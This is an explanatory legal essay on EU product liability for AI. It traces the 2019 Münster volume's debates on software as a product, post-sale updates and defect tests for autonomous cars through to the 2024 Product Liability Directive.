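# Product liability for AI in the 2019 Münster volume edited by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer

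## The 1985 Directive, the 2019 volume and the steps to the 2022 proposal

Product liability is the branch of civil law that makes a producer pay when its product injures someone or damages their property. In the European Union it is based on Council Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), which requires every member state to give injured people a claim against the producer in national law. The Directive predates the consumer internet, and by the late 2010s lawyers were asking whether it was still adequate for self-driving cars, household robots and other products that use artificial intelligence (AI), whose behaviour can change after the sale.

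Law professors from several European countries took up that question at a colloquium in Münster, Germany, in April 2018. Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019) collected their papers in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*. The contributors disagreed about how much of the 1985 Directive could stay as it was. The European Commission proposed a replacement on 28 September 2022. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it, with amendments, in October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive).

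### How a claim under the 1985 Directive works

Four articles of the 1985 Directive contain most of its scheme. Article 2 defines a product as any movable, including electricity, which leaves unclear whether software is a product. Under Article 4, the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Under Article 6, a product is defective when it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, taking all circumstances into account, including its presentation, its reasonably expected use and the time when the producer put it into circulation. Article 7 gives the producer a closed list of defences, which the producer must prove.

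Two of these defences matter most for AI. Under the later-defect defence, a producer escapes liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. Under the development-risk defence, it must show that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A producer also escapes liability by showing that it never put the product into circulation, did not make it for sale or in the course of business, or had to follow a mandatory rule that caused the defect. The maker of a component has a further defence if the design of the finished product caused the defect.

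The claimant does not have to show that the producer did anything wrong. The *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which European Commission staff prepared for that year's proposal, explains this by the growing complexity of production in the twentieth century, which made fault very hard for injured people to prove. Injured people can sue the manufacturer of the finished product, the makers of components and raw materials, the importer, and any firm that puts its own trade mark on the goods. A seller is also liable if nobody can identify the producer and the seller does not name one.

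In return, the claim covers only death, personal injury and damage of more than 500 euros to consumer property. The claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. The producer's liability ends ten years after the product went into circulation.

A Commission evaluation published in 2018 found only 798 court cases under the 1985 Directive across the EU between 2000 and 2016, and the injured party won about 60 per cent of them. Many settlements and lower-court judgments never become public, and the Commission later estimated that there were actually between 209 and 452 court cases a year, with some 1,255 to 3,165 claims settled outside court. The evaluation found only one case about new digital technology, so courts had hardly begun to apply the Directive to the subject that the scholars discussed in Münster.

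### Fault, defect and pure strict liability

Much of the disagreement in the volume depends on a distinction between three grounds of liability. The distinction is easier to see in a hypothetical case where a robotic lawnmower leaves its owner's garden and injures a neighbour.

If the neighbour relies on fault, she has to prove what standard of care the law required and how some person, perhaps the owner or a programmer, fell short of it. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies explains that AI makes this harder because there are no settled models of how such systems ought to function, and because a system can go on learning without direct human control. A developer who used the best knowledge available at launch may have breached no duty.

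Under the 1985 Directive she must show that the mower was less safe than people are entitled to expect, rather than that anyone acted carelessly. If it was, the manufacturer has to pay even if it took every possible care. Under pure strict liability, the neighbour would need to prove only that the operation of the mower caused her injury, even if the mower had no defect. European states already apply rules of this kind to some dangerous things. Under section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act, for example, the keeper of a car is strictly liable for accidents, and the German legislature deliberately left that rule unchanged when it adapted the Act to automated vehicles.

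The 1985 Directive does not require the claimant to prove fault, which is why lawyers often call it a strict liability regime. The claimant must still prove a defect, and for a machine that learns, this requirement can bring back much of the difficulty that the drafters meant to remove.

### The colloquium and its contributors

The University of Münster's programme, *Liability for Robotics and in the Internet of Things* (2018), lists nine papers over 12 and 13 April 2018, followed by a panel that included Commission officials and Mady Delvaux-Stehres, the MEP who had steered the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The volume has ten main chapters because Georg Borges added one on insurance and compensation funds.

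Sebastian Lohsse and Reiner Schulze, two of the three editors, were professors of law at Münster. The third, Dirk Staudenmayer, was head of the contract law unit in the Commission's Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers and an honorary professor at the university. He wrote in a personal capacity, and a note to the introduction states that its opinions do not bind the Commission. The Commission had set up an expert group on the subject a month before the colloquium, and it published its communication on AI, with a staff paper on liability, less than two weeks afterwards.

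Five contributors dealt most directly with product liability. Gerhard Wagner of the Humboldt University of Berlin thought the manufacturer was best placed to avoid accidents, and proposed judging an autonomous system by the accidents of all units running the same algorithm. Jean-Sébastien Borghetti of Paris II was more doubtful about the whole approach. In the title of his talk, as announced by the University of Münster, he asked whether defectiveness is an appropriate notion for damage of this kind. Bernhard Koch of Innsbruck examined the 1985 Directive element by element, from recoverable loss to the burden of proof, to see whether it needed an update or a new version. According to the chapter outline in Lohsse and colleagues, Cristina Amato of Brescia traced the problem to how national courts handle proof of a defect, and looked to harmonised technical standards. Herbert Zech, then at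 Basel, distinguished the risks of self-learning from the statistical errors of deep learning and from the opacity of the resulting systems, and considered product liability alongside regulation, fault and strict liability as possible responses.

### What the editors concluded

In their introduction, Lohsse and colleagues identify two problems. Autonomous systems can act in ways that nobody predicted, and it may be impossible to find out what caused the damage in a network of connected devices with many suppliers. They doubt that producer liability can deal with all of this, since many risks depend on how, and how much, someone uses a system and "can hardly be traced back to a defect". They therefore see a case for adding strict liability of the operator or user. They argue that the operator creates the increased risk by keeping the system running and benefits from doing so, and they are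 unconvinced by the objection that operators cannot foresee what a self-learning system will do either.

They are less decided about the form of such a rule. A single general clause would cover technology that does not exist yet, but its limits would be hard to draw, and in the worst case it might cover every use of AI in a smartphone. Rules for particular sectors, such as road traffic or medical products, could build on existing law but would always lag behind the technology. They think neither kind would be likely to survive without insurance.

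The introduction concludes, conservatively, that "a careful readjustment of traditional concepts of liability will probably be sufficient". The editors add that none of the old concepts will be enough alone, and they call for a layered combination of them, sector by sector. This conclusion summarises the general direction of the colloquium's discussion more than it settles the question. The editors rule out wholly new concepts but leave open which sectors need which layer. Their position is broad enough to fit both Wagner's confidence in the manufacturer's liability and Borghetti's doubts about defect.

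### From the volume to the 2022 proposal

Several people and documents connect the volume with the later legislation, but only some of these connections are evidence that the volume had any effect.

The most substantial link in personnel is the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which worked in two formations. The first was supposed to draft guidance on interpreting the 1985 Directive. According to the Commission, the formation's members could not agree on how far the Directive covered software, how to deal with updates, or how far courts could use presumptions to help claimants, and they never completed the guidance. The Münster contributors had differed on largely the same questions.

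The other formation, on new technologies, met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and published its report in November 2019. (References to the Expert Group from here on are to this formation.) Its annex lists sixteen members, four of whom had written chapters for the volume: Borges, Ernst Karner, Koch and Gerald Spindler. Wagner, Borghetti, Amato and Zech were not among them. On producers the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended:

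- strict liability for defects in products and components, whether tangible or digital;
- liability for defects that appear after the sale, as long as the producer still controls updates, with no development-risk defence;
- a reversed burden of proving the defect where proof would be disproportionately difficult or expensive.

In 2022 the Commission accepted the first of these and the part of the second that concerns control. It kept the development-risk defence and rejected a reversal of the burden of proof in favour of milder help for claimants. It thus adopted only some of the group's recommendations, although it had appointed the group itself and cites its report.

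Karner and Koch also wrote a comparative study of civil liability for AI for the Commission with Mark Geistfeld of New York University, published in 2021. It dealt mainly with national tort law, so it was more relevant to a companion proposal on fault-based liability than to the reform of product liability. Koch and Borghetti then helped write the response of the European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers, to the Commission's public consultation, which ran from October 2021 to January 2022. The impact assessment cites that response on several points, including that producers keep control of digital products after the sale. After both proposals were published, the institute's *ELI Feedback on the EC Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* welcomed them as "promising legislative projects".

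There is much less evidence that the volume itself was cited. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022) credits the Expert Group's report by name. The notes to the memorandum's account of reasons, consultation and evidence do not mention the volume, but for the "many publications" behind the legal analysis they refer to a bibliography in a contractor's study.

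The impact assessment cites Wagner's "Robot Liability" twice, though neither citation names the volume. One citation supports the principle that liability should fall on the party best able to minimise the risk, and the other appears in a discussion of who is liable for software that a third party supplies. Both date the text to 2018, and one describes it as a paper for the Münster colloquium. One refers to page 11, but Wagner's chapter in the volume begins on page 27, so the Commission's staff had evidently read a version that circulated separately.

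The impact assessment also cites Koch, for a later essay of 2020. The Commission had considered easing the burden of proof only for selected technologies such as AI. It decided against this, citing Koch, because such a list would soon be out of date and would favour some victims over others. This reasoning goes against the editors' preference for solutions by sector.

None of this proves that the volume changed the proposal. The impact assessment also relies repeatedly on a 2016 handbook on European product liability in the era of new technologies, edited by Piotr Machnikowski, who later sat on the Expert Group. Where the volume and the proposal agree, both may have drawn on a debate that began before the colloquium. Staudenmayer's post is also weak evidence, because a different directorate-general, for the internal market and industry, led the revision. Some of the same scholars took part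 at several stages, and the Commission used one of the Münster papers. Any further influence can only be inferred from similarities between the ideas.

### The law in December 2026

The 2024 Directive has been in force since 8 December 2024, but it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must also transpose it by that date, which gives them about two years instead of the twelve months the Commission had proposed. In early December 2026, the 1985 Directive therefore still governs every product in use in the EU, and it will continue to govern products placed on the market before the changeover. Because liability under the 1985 Directive lasts for ten years, courts may be applying it to AI products well into the 2030s.

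Transposition matters to claimants because a directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. If a state transposes the directive late, an injured person has to rely on the old national statute, which the courts must then interpret in line with the new directive as far as possible. In Germany, the federal cabinet approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act in December 2025, which opened the parliamentary stage.

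The Commission had presented a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, on the same day as the product liability proposal. It was meant to make it easier to obtain information and prove fault in claims under national law where an AI system was involved. In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the companion proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against the operators and users of AI systems, for whom Lohsse and colleagues had considered strict liability, therefore remain subject to each member state's own tort law.

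## Whether software and updates are products

Article 2 of the 1985 Directive limits product liability to movables and electricity. Its drafters had in mind material objects that a producer sells once and then no longer controls. Software fits this model poorly because it has no physical form of its own and its maker can keep changing it for years after the sale. If a program is not a product, a person it injures has no claim under the Directive against its developer and must rely on a contract or prove fault.

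### One faulty program, supplied in three ways

Suppose a developer writes a program for a car's emergency brakes, and a mistake in the code prevents the program from recognising cyclists at dusk. A car that uses the program hits a cyclist.

If the carmaker installed the program at the factory, the cyclist can sue the carmaker under the 1985 Directive, because the car is a movable and the program is part of it. In their response for the European Law Institute, *European Commission's Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022) treat pre-installed operating software as clearly a component, whose flaws can make the whole item defective. They thought it was still unsettled whether she could also sue the developer as the manufacturer of a component, and they wanted the legislature to allow it.

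Suppose the car's owner buys the program separately on a USB stick. The stick is a movable, and many lawyers thought this enough to bring the program under the Directive. If the owner downloads the program instead, he receives nothing tangible, and the same lawyers would say there is no product, even though the code, the mistake and the injury are identical. Felix Winter describes this view as the prevailing opinion across Europe and calls the distinction arbitrary.

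Others described the state of opinion differently. Philipp Lerch, commenting on the 2022 proposal, refers to the "widely accepted notion that software is indeed a product". The German consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband's *Rechtspolitischer Handlungsbedarf im Haftungsrecht, insbesondere für digitale Anwendungen* (2018) called for Article 2, or at least the German Product Liability Act, to be clarified on software, and pointed out that the Court of Justice had had no opportunity to rule on the main questions. Lawyers therefore disagreed about which view most of them held, and an injured person could not know in advance which view a national court would take.

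When goods come from outside Europe, the injured person can usually sue the importer. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies noted that updates and data downloaded directly from abroad typically have no importer, so the injured person may have nobody to sue within the European Economic Area.

### How the contributors read Article 2

In their introduction to the volume, Lohsse and colleagues ask whether a programmer would be liable if a mistake in the code led connected hardware to cause damage, or whether the word "moveables" rules this out. They leave the question open and refer readers to the chapters by Wagner, Koch and Gerald Spindler.

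Wagner, in "Robot Liability", regards software bundled with hardware as the easy case, since the Directive covers the device as a whole. For downloaded code, he finds that the Directive's mention of electricity can support either side. Electricity is intangible, so the drafters may not have considered physical form essential, and code should be treated the same way. Or they may have had to name electricity because "movables" would otherwise have left it out, in which case other intangible things they did not name remain outside the Directive. Wagner prefers a functional reading, on which "movables" excludes only land and services and a program is a product however it reaches the user.

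His reading treats software the same whether it is supplied on a stick or as a download. It also makes the boundary between products and services much more important. The Expert Group observed that this boundary had caused no insurmountable difficulties so far, but that in AI systems products and services interact all the time and no sharp separation is feasible. For example, a program that runs on its provider's computers might be a product that the customer uses remotely or a service that the provider performs.

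Koch had published an essay on product liability for data in 2017, before the colloquium. The 2022 response, which he and Borghetti wrote with five other scholars, recommends a new definition of "product" that would cover goods with digital elements, digital content and certain digital services. Because it is a collective text written almost four years after the colloquium, it is better evidence of the reform they came to support than of what either of them argued in Münster. Wagner would reach a similar result by interpreting the old text, while they wanted the legislature to write a new one.

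### Updates and the moment of circulation

Even a court that accepted Wagner's reading would face a second problem, because the 1985 Directive requires it to assess the product as of the time the producer put it into circulation. The safety that people may expect depends on that time, and the later-defect defence protects a producer whose product was not defective then.

Suppose the braking program worked properly when the carmaker sold the car, but two years later the carmaker sent out an update containing the mistake. The carmaker can invoke the later-defect defence because the car was safe when it went into circulation. The cyclist might reply that the update is itself a product, which the carmaker put into circulation on the day of its release. Since the update was downloaded, her reply succeeds only if downloaded code is a product. On the narrow reading of Article 2 it is not, so her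 claim fails for both the car and the update.

She is in an even weaker position if the carmaker learned of a dangerous flaw and did nothing, because there is no new code she could call a product, and the 1985 Directive does not oblige producers to monitor their products after the sale.

Koch and colleagues added that, after several over-the-air updates, a producer could argue that a flaw in the current software is no longer a problem with the physical item. They thought that a victim should not have to prove whether the flaw was there originally or came with an update. They were even less certain about software that a device needs to work but that an independent firm supplies.

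The Expert Group proposed to solve both problems together. It argued that digital products should be treated like tangible ones because digital content now does much of what tangible goods did in 1985, and because the usual justifications for product liability do not depend on physical form. A software firm, like any other manufacturer, can prevent accidents and spread their cost over all its buyers. Under the group's proposal, liability for defects that arise after the sale would depend on the producer's control of updates.

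Because producers can keep control of a product after it enters circulation, that moment should lose its importance. The old rule made sense when a producer could not change a product, such as a toaster, after it left the factory, but a carmaker may be able to rewrite a car's braking program overnight. The Expert Group therefore wanted producers to be liable for faulty updates and digital services that they supplied or approved, and for failing to provide updates necessary for safety. It limited liability for missing updates to the period in which the producer has a duty to provide them. As a parallel, it cited two 2019 EU directives, on the sale of goods and on digital content, which already make sellers and suppliers responsible for updates under contract law.

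In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, Wagner (2022) argues that the manufacturer of an autonomous system should be liable because it programmed the system and usually keeps some control through updates, while the user loses nearly all influence over what the system does. Liability should therefore give the manufacturer a reason to keep improving the system's safety.

### What the Commission proposed and what became law

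The 2022 proposal kept the word "movables" and added software to the definition of a product, which already covered electricity. It also added digital manufacturing files, which contain the instructions a machine such as a 3D printer needs to make an object. Lerch found the inclusion of software eye-catching but "unspectacular". In substance, the Commission proposed to write into law the result Wagner had reached by interpretation.

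As a compromise, the Commission left services as such outside the regime but counted a "related service" as a component of the product. A related service is a digital service so closely integrated into or connected with a product that the product could not perform one or more of its functions without it. One example is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. If wrong data makes a car unsafe, the car itself is defective, and the carmaker is liable if the service was within its control.

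This definition closely follows the wording of the 2019 directive on the sale of goods, which Koch and colleagues had recommended as a model. The Commission could equally have taken the wording directly from that directive, so the similarity is weak evidence that it followed their advice.

The proposal kept the later-defect defence for ordinary cases but withdrew it where the defect was due to a related service, to software (including updates and upgrades) or to the lack of updates necessary to maintain safety, provided that the cause was within the manufacturer's control. In the example of the faulty update, the carmaker could no longer escape liability by showing that the car had no defect when it left the factory. If the owner had failed to install a safety update that the carmaker had made available, its absence would be outside the carmaker's control. The proposal did not adopt the Expert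 Group's limit for missing updates and relied on control alone.

The Parliament and the Council accepted this structure. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, observes that courts no longer judge defects from a strictly *ex ante* perspective, because the law now takes account of the manufacturer's continued control. If the manufacturer keeps control after the sale, a court may consider the product's safety up to the moment that control ends.

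The final text also widened the concept of control. Under the proposal, a manufacturer had control over changes and components that it authorised. The 2024 Directive adds that a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through a third party. A carmaker therefore cannot avoid responsibility by deciding to stop supporting a model. The Directive makes the manufacturer pay for damage that results from a missing update, but it does not require anyone to issue one. The International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive* concludes that manufacturers who can keep their software safe through updates have an obligation to do so, but the actual duty to provide security updates is in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

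Control has limits where other firms are involved. A manufacturer does not consent to another firm's service merely by making the connection technically possible, recommending a brand or failing to prohibit the service. A carmaker is therefore not automatically liable for every navigation app its dashboard accepts.

The other notable change concerns free and open-source software, which anyone may use, modify and pass on. The Commission had mentioned an exemption for it only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a directive but does not lay down rules. Article 2 of the 2024 Directive exempts such software if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

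If volunteers had written the braking program and published it for free, the cyclist could not sue them under the 2024 Directive. If a carmaker had then built the program into its cars, she could sue the carmaker for the defect in the volunteers' code. The exemption therefore protects the people who share the code, while the victim can still sue a firm that has used it in a commercial product. Someone who installs the free program directly has no such firm to sue.

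### The case against covering standalone software

Even supporters of the reform acknowledge that strict liability for software sold on its own has a drawback. Koch and colleagues warn that a regime that goes too far in protecting individuals could discourage innovation. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) points out, citing Koch's chapter in the volume, that defects are the exception in traditional products, whereas errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable. A rule designed for occasional defects might therefore burden software developers much more heavily. Customers also have contractual claims, and anyone can sue a careless developer under national tort law.

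Most software errors, however, would never lead to a claim. The injured person must show that the program lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, and most bugs do not make a program unsafe in that sense. Her loss must also be of a kind the law covers. The 2024 Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It does not cover the mere disclosure of data or pure economic loss, such as money lost through flawed investment software.

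The argument that liability deters innovation must also consider the earlier legal uncertainty. In its discussion of strict liability in general, the Expert Group argued that the deterrent effect is even stronger while liability remains entirely unresolved, because firms can neither predict the risk nor easily insure against it. An injured cyclist who never bought anything from the developer has no contract to rely on, and product liability was meant to spare her from having to prove fault.

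These replies are convincing for large software firms, but less so for a small developer whose component ends up in millions of devices. The 2024 Directive makes one concession by letting a manufacturer that builds such a component into its product agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from the developer if it is a micro or small enterprise. The injured person can still sue the small developer directly.

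### Where software ends and information or services begin

The 2024 Directive settles the old dispute about downloads. Under its recitals, software is a product whether it is on a device, reached through a network or the cloud, or supplied as a service. Information, such as media files, e-books and the mere source code of software, is not a product. Services as such also remain excluded.

The boundary between products and information comes from *KRONE* (C-65/20), which the Court of Justice decided in June 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat pain with a poultice of grated horseradish and to leave it on for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was a service distinct from the printed copy. Since the newspaper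 was a tangible movable, the judgment also counts against the idea that a physical carrier brings its contents under product liability.

The European Law Institute applies *KRONE* to AI in its paper of June 2026, of which Koch was a main author and Borghetti a further author. Its example is a social media platform that shows a user the same mistaken recipe. If the platform merely displays another user's post, it should have the same protection as the newspaper. If its AI system generates the recipe, the harm comes from the way the software functions, and the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. The Institute reaches the same result where the system has wrongly learned in training to select only the recipes with the longest treatment time, although many correct versions are available.

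The line between displaying and selecting will be hard to apply. A platform's system always chooses which posts to show, so the injured user would have to prove that a fault in the ranking caused this particular choice. A court might also take a more literal view of the statement that information is not a product, and apply it to a chatbot's written answers.

The boundary between products and services matters even more for chatbots and social media. In the United States, thousands of plaintiffs have sued chatbot and social media companies over addiction, depression and suicide, and a Los Angeles jury has found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms. The European Law Institute expects similar cases in Europe. It suggests that whether software counts as a product or a service should depend on who primarily uses it. Someone who buys a car uses a product, while a taxi passenger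 receives a service from the company that uses the car. For software, a court would ask who chose the program for the task, who decides when it runs, who enters the data or instructions, and who first checks the result.

By these criteria a companion chatbot is clearly a product, because the customer decides to use it and writes the prompts. So is an app that checks photographs of a user's skin for signs of cancer. When a hospital uses a diagnostic system on a patient's tissue, the system is a product for the purposes of its developer's liability, but the hospital provides a service. A social network's content moderation may also be part of a service, because the platform runs it and decides how it works.

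Even then, the platform might be liable as the manufacturer of its own tools. In *Veedfald* (C-203/99, 2001), a hospital made a defective fluid that another hospital of the same municipality used in treating a patient. The Court of Justice held that the fluid had been put into circulation although nobody had sold it. The European Law Institute considers extending this to a platform that develops a defective moderation system for its own use, but accepts that the Court might refuse where software and service are so closely linked. Finally, it suggests treating the platform's app as the product and the network behind it as a related service, but concedes that the Court may find this too far-fetched.

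## What makes an autonomous system defective

Once a court accepts that a program is a product, the injured person must still show that it was defective. Under Article 6 of the 1985 Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, but the article does not specify how much safety that is. Courts could usually judge a toaster or a ladder without a more exact measure. An autonomous car is harder to judge because even a well-designed one will sometimes injure people, and a court has to decide which of those injuries the manufacturer must pay for.

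### Consumer expectations and the risk/utility test

Lawyers read Article 6 in two ways. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public may legitimately expect. Under the risk/utility test, a design is defective if an alternative design would have avoided accident costs greater than its own added cost. Suppose a better camera would add 50 euros to the price of a car and prevent accidents costing an average of 80 euros per car. A car without the camera is defective under this test, but would not be if the camera added 200 euros.

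The wording of Article 6 points towards consumer expectations, but Wagner prefers the risk/utility test. He argued in 2022 that a court cannot simply conduct a survey, because most people expect a product to be safe and have never thought about the exact level of safety or its effect on the price. If the court asks instead what people are entitled to expect, it needs a way to determine that. No product can be made perfectly safe, so he thinks the court has to compare costs and benefits.

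Public expectations are an especially poor guide for new technology. If the public distrusts self-driving cars at first, the legal standard will be lowest when the cars are probably most dangerous. If advertising persuades people that the cars never fail, the standard may become impossible to meet.

National courts disagree on how to decide whether a product is defective. Wagner reports that the German Federal Court of Justice uses the risk/utility test for design defects and that the English High Court leaned towards it in 2016, while France's Cour de cassation has refused to weigh the risks of medicines against their benefits. In an older English case, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, some of them before anyone could detect the virus in a given bag of blood. The High Court held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled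 to expect clean blood, and that it was irrelevant whether anyone could have avoided the infection. Under that approach, a maker of autonomous cars would gain little from proving that its cars rarely crash.

### Manufacturing defects and design defects

The choice of test hardly matters for a manufacturing defect, where a single unit departs from the manufacturer's own specifications. The classic example is the exploding soda bottle in *Escola v Coca Cola* (California, 1944). Courts compare the unit with the specifications and do not ask whether more care would have prevented the mistake. In "Robot Liability", Wagner classes an incomplete installation or a stray bug as a manufacturing defect. If one car received a damaged copy of its braking program and hit a cyclist, the cyclist could prove a defect by comparing that copy with the intact ones.

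Manufacturing defects will be rare, because copying software produces very little variation. Most disputes will concern the design, which is the same in every car. The manufacturer's plan is then itself in question, so the court needs another standard to judge it by. Machine learning adds a difficulty, because nobody writes down in advance what a trained system should do in each situation, so there may be no specification from which a particular swerve or failure to brake departs.

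A claimant injured by an ordinary machine can point to a specific alternative design, such as a guard over a saw blade. For a trained driving system, the alternative is often a different version of the whole program, which might have avoided this accident but caused others. Wagner therefore considered three standards for judging the system's driving as a whole.

### A careful driver, the whole fleet or the best algorithm

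A court could ask whether a reasonable human driver would have avoided the accident. Judges already ask this in negligence cases, but Wagner rejects the test because machines and people cause different accidents. A computer does not get drunk or fall asleep, but it may miss things that almost any driver would see. Wagner (2022), in *The Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, discusses an investigation that the US road safety regulator ordered in June of that year into some 830,000 Teslas, after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles standing on or beside the road. The example is imperfect because Tesla's Autopilot requires the driver to keep watching, and an attentive driver should have intervened. But it shows the kind of accident for which a manufacturer would always have to pay under this test, with no credit for the accidents its system prevented.

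Under Wagner's system-oriented test, an autonomous system is defective if all the units running the same algorithm together cause too many accidents. This fits the decision the manufacturer makes, because it cannot improve one car on its own, and a change that prevents collisions with parked fire engines may lead to more sudden braking elsewhere. The test does not specify how many accidents are too many. The average human driver's safety record is an obvious minimum standard, but it will become too lenient once most systems drive better than people.

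The remaining candidate for the standard is the best algorithm on the market. This keeps the standard rising, but it would make every other manufacturer's product defective, even one that was only slightly less safe. Wagner admits that he has not solved this difficulty.

The following table applies the three comparisons to invented figures for injury accidents per 100 million kilometres. It covers human drivers and three fleets, each with its own algorithm. The table uses the human average as the limit for the system-oriented test.

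| | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury accidents | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Accidents a careful driver would have avoided | – | 8 | 6 | 45 |
| Careful driver | – | Liable for 8 of 20 | Liable for 6 of 30 | Liable for 45 of 60 |
| System-oriented test | – | Not defective | Not defective | Defective |
| Best algorithm | – | Not defective | Defective | Defective |

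Fleet A is the safest of the three, but if the cars are compared with a careful driver, its manufacturer pays for more accidents than Fleet B's. The manufacturer of Fleet B could reduce its liability by making its cars fail more like human drivers, even if they injured more people. The system-oriented test removes this incentive, but a person has no claim against the manufacturer under that test if a Fleet A car injures them in a way that any driver would have avoided.

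The risk/utility test offers a way to judge Fleet B, the hard case, without treating every product except the best as defective. Suppose that an average accident costs 60,000 euros and that the manufacturer of Fleet B could match Fleet A for an extra 400,000 euros per 100 million kilometres. Avoiding ten accidents would save 600,000 euros, so Fleet B would be defective. If the improvement cost 900,000 euros, Fleet B would not be defective. The calculation is simple once the court has the figures, but the cost of a different algorithm is largely known only to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that investigates a safer design and rejects it also creates evidence that claimants can use, which may discourage it from investigating.

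The Expert Group suggested a standard that changes over time for deciding when an operator should be liable for an autonomous system as it would be for a human assistant. The group would judge the system by the standard for people until machines outperform them, and then by the performance of comparable technology that the operator could be expected to use. If this approach were applied to defects, Wagner's candidates would apply one after another. The approach would not settle how far behind the best system a product may be.

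### Problems with a fleet-wide test

Accident rates are comparable only if the fleets do similar work. A fleet that drives mainly on motorways in good weather will look safer than one that delivers parcels in a city. Accidents and errors also differ in severity. A diagnostic system may raise more false alarms than a doctor but overlook fewer tumours, so comparing their total errors does not show which is safer.

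New fleets will have had too few accidents for a court to judge them reliably. Suppose a fleet as safe as Fleet A has driven only 10 million kilometres. On average it would have had two accidents, but there is about a one in seven chance of four or more, which would make its accident rate look at least twice as high as it is. A court would therefore be most likely to misjudge a system soon after its launch, when there is little other evidence about it.

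Partly automated cars also raise the question of whether to count accidents that happen when drivers trust the system too much and stop watching the road. The manufacturer may blame these drivers for misuse, but producers must allow for foreseeable misuse. Plaintiffs in the United States have argued that a Tesla's design was defective because the car did not alert an inattentive driver. A name such as "Autopilot" is also part of the product's presentation, which courts must consider under Article 6.

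European case law gives some support for assessing products as a group. *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13 and C-504/13, 2015) concerned pacemakers and implanted defibrillators that might fail. The Court of Justice held that if products of the same series have a potential defect, a court may treat all of them as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. This helped claimants, who did not have to wait for their devices to fail. Wagner's test would also help manufacturers, because the fleet's good record would defeat a claim about one bad accident. *Boston Scientific* does not go that far, and the English blood case supports the opposite view. A claimant could argue that she was entitled to expect a car not to drive into a parked fire engine, whatever the fleet's overall record.

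The test also gives a manufacturer little reason to improve once its fleet has passed. If the limit is 50 accidents, the manufacturer of Fleet A saves nothing in damages by reducing accidents from 20 to 15. The injured or their insurers bear the cost of the remaining accidents, and the price of the car does not reflect that cost.

### Replacing defect with strict liability

These problems led some contributors to question whether liability should require a defect. Borghetti (2019), in *How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?*, found it hard to apply consumer expectations to AI and doubted that defect was the right basis for liability. A deeper reason for doubt is that a finding that an autonomous car was not defective no longer directs the loss to someone who could have prevented it. If a car with a human driver has no defect, product liability leaves the loss where it falls, partly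 because drivers can often prevent accidents with a sound car. The passenger in an autonomous car can do very little to prevent an accident, and the pedestrian in front of it can perhaps do nothing.

Pure strict liability would remove the need to find a standard. The manufacturers in the example would pay for 20, 30 and 60 accidents, so each would save money by preventing one more. Wagner considered this as a fallback for manufacturers who control the algorithm. It fits his view that these manufacturers are best placed to avoid accidents, but it is less convincing for unbundled products, where the buyer may have installed another firm's software or changed a setting that affects safety.

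Others would place strict liability on the operator. The Expert Group, whose members included Karner and Spindler, recommended it for technologies that operate in public spaces and may typically cause significant harm. In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed a regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. The proposal distinguished the frontend operator, who uses the system and benefits from it, from the backend operator, who keeps supplying data and services and is often the manufacturer. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, the Parliament's July 2020 study, had favored holding strictly liable whichever party can best control and manage the risk, which would vary with the technology.

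Wagner strongly opposed the Parliament's plan. He compared the user of an autonomous car to a bus passenger, who should not pay for the bus's accidents. Users can still reduce the risk by travelling less, but he argued that manufacturers could account for this by charging according to use, as motor insurers already do. His argument is persuasive for a private owner who has no control over how her car drives, but weaker for a company that chooses where and when to run a fleet of delivery robots.

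Strict liability might also make safer machines more expensive and delay their adoption. With the invented figures, it would add 1.2 cents per kilometre to the cost of Fleet A. Human drivers cause accidents costing 3 cents per kilometre, so Fleet A would be at a disadvantage only if those drivers or their insurers had to pay for a much smaller share of the harm. In Germany, the keeper's strict liability covers both kinds of car and protects most people injured on the road, so the test of defect matters mainly to the keeper's insurer, which may try to recover what it paid from the manufacturer. A neighbour injured by a robotic lawnmower has no comparable protection.

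In 2022, Koch and colleagues, including Borghetti, raised a different objection. They asked why someone hit by a self-driving car should obtain compensation more easily than someone hit by an ordinary one. They thought a special regime would need justification, although a regime tailored to AI might be preferable for risks outside the 1985 Directive.

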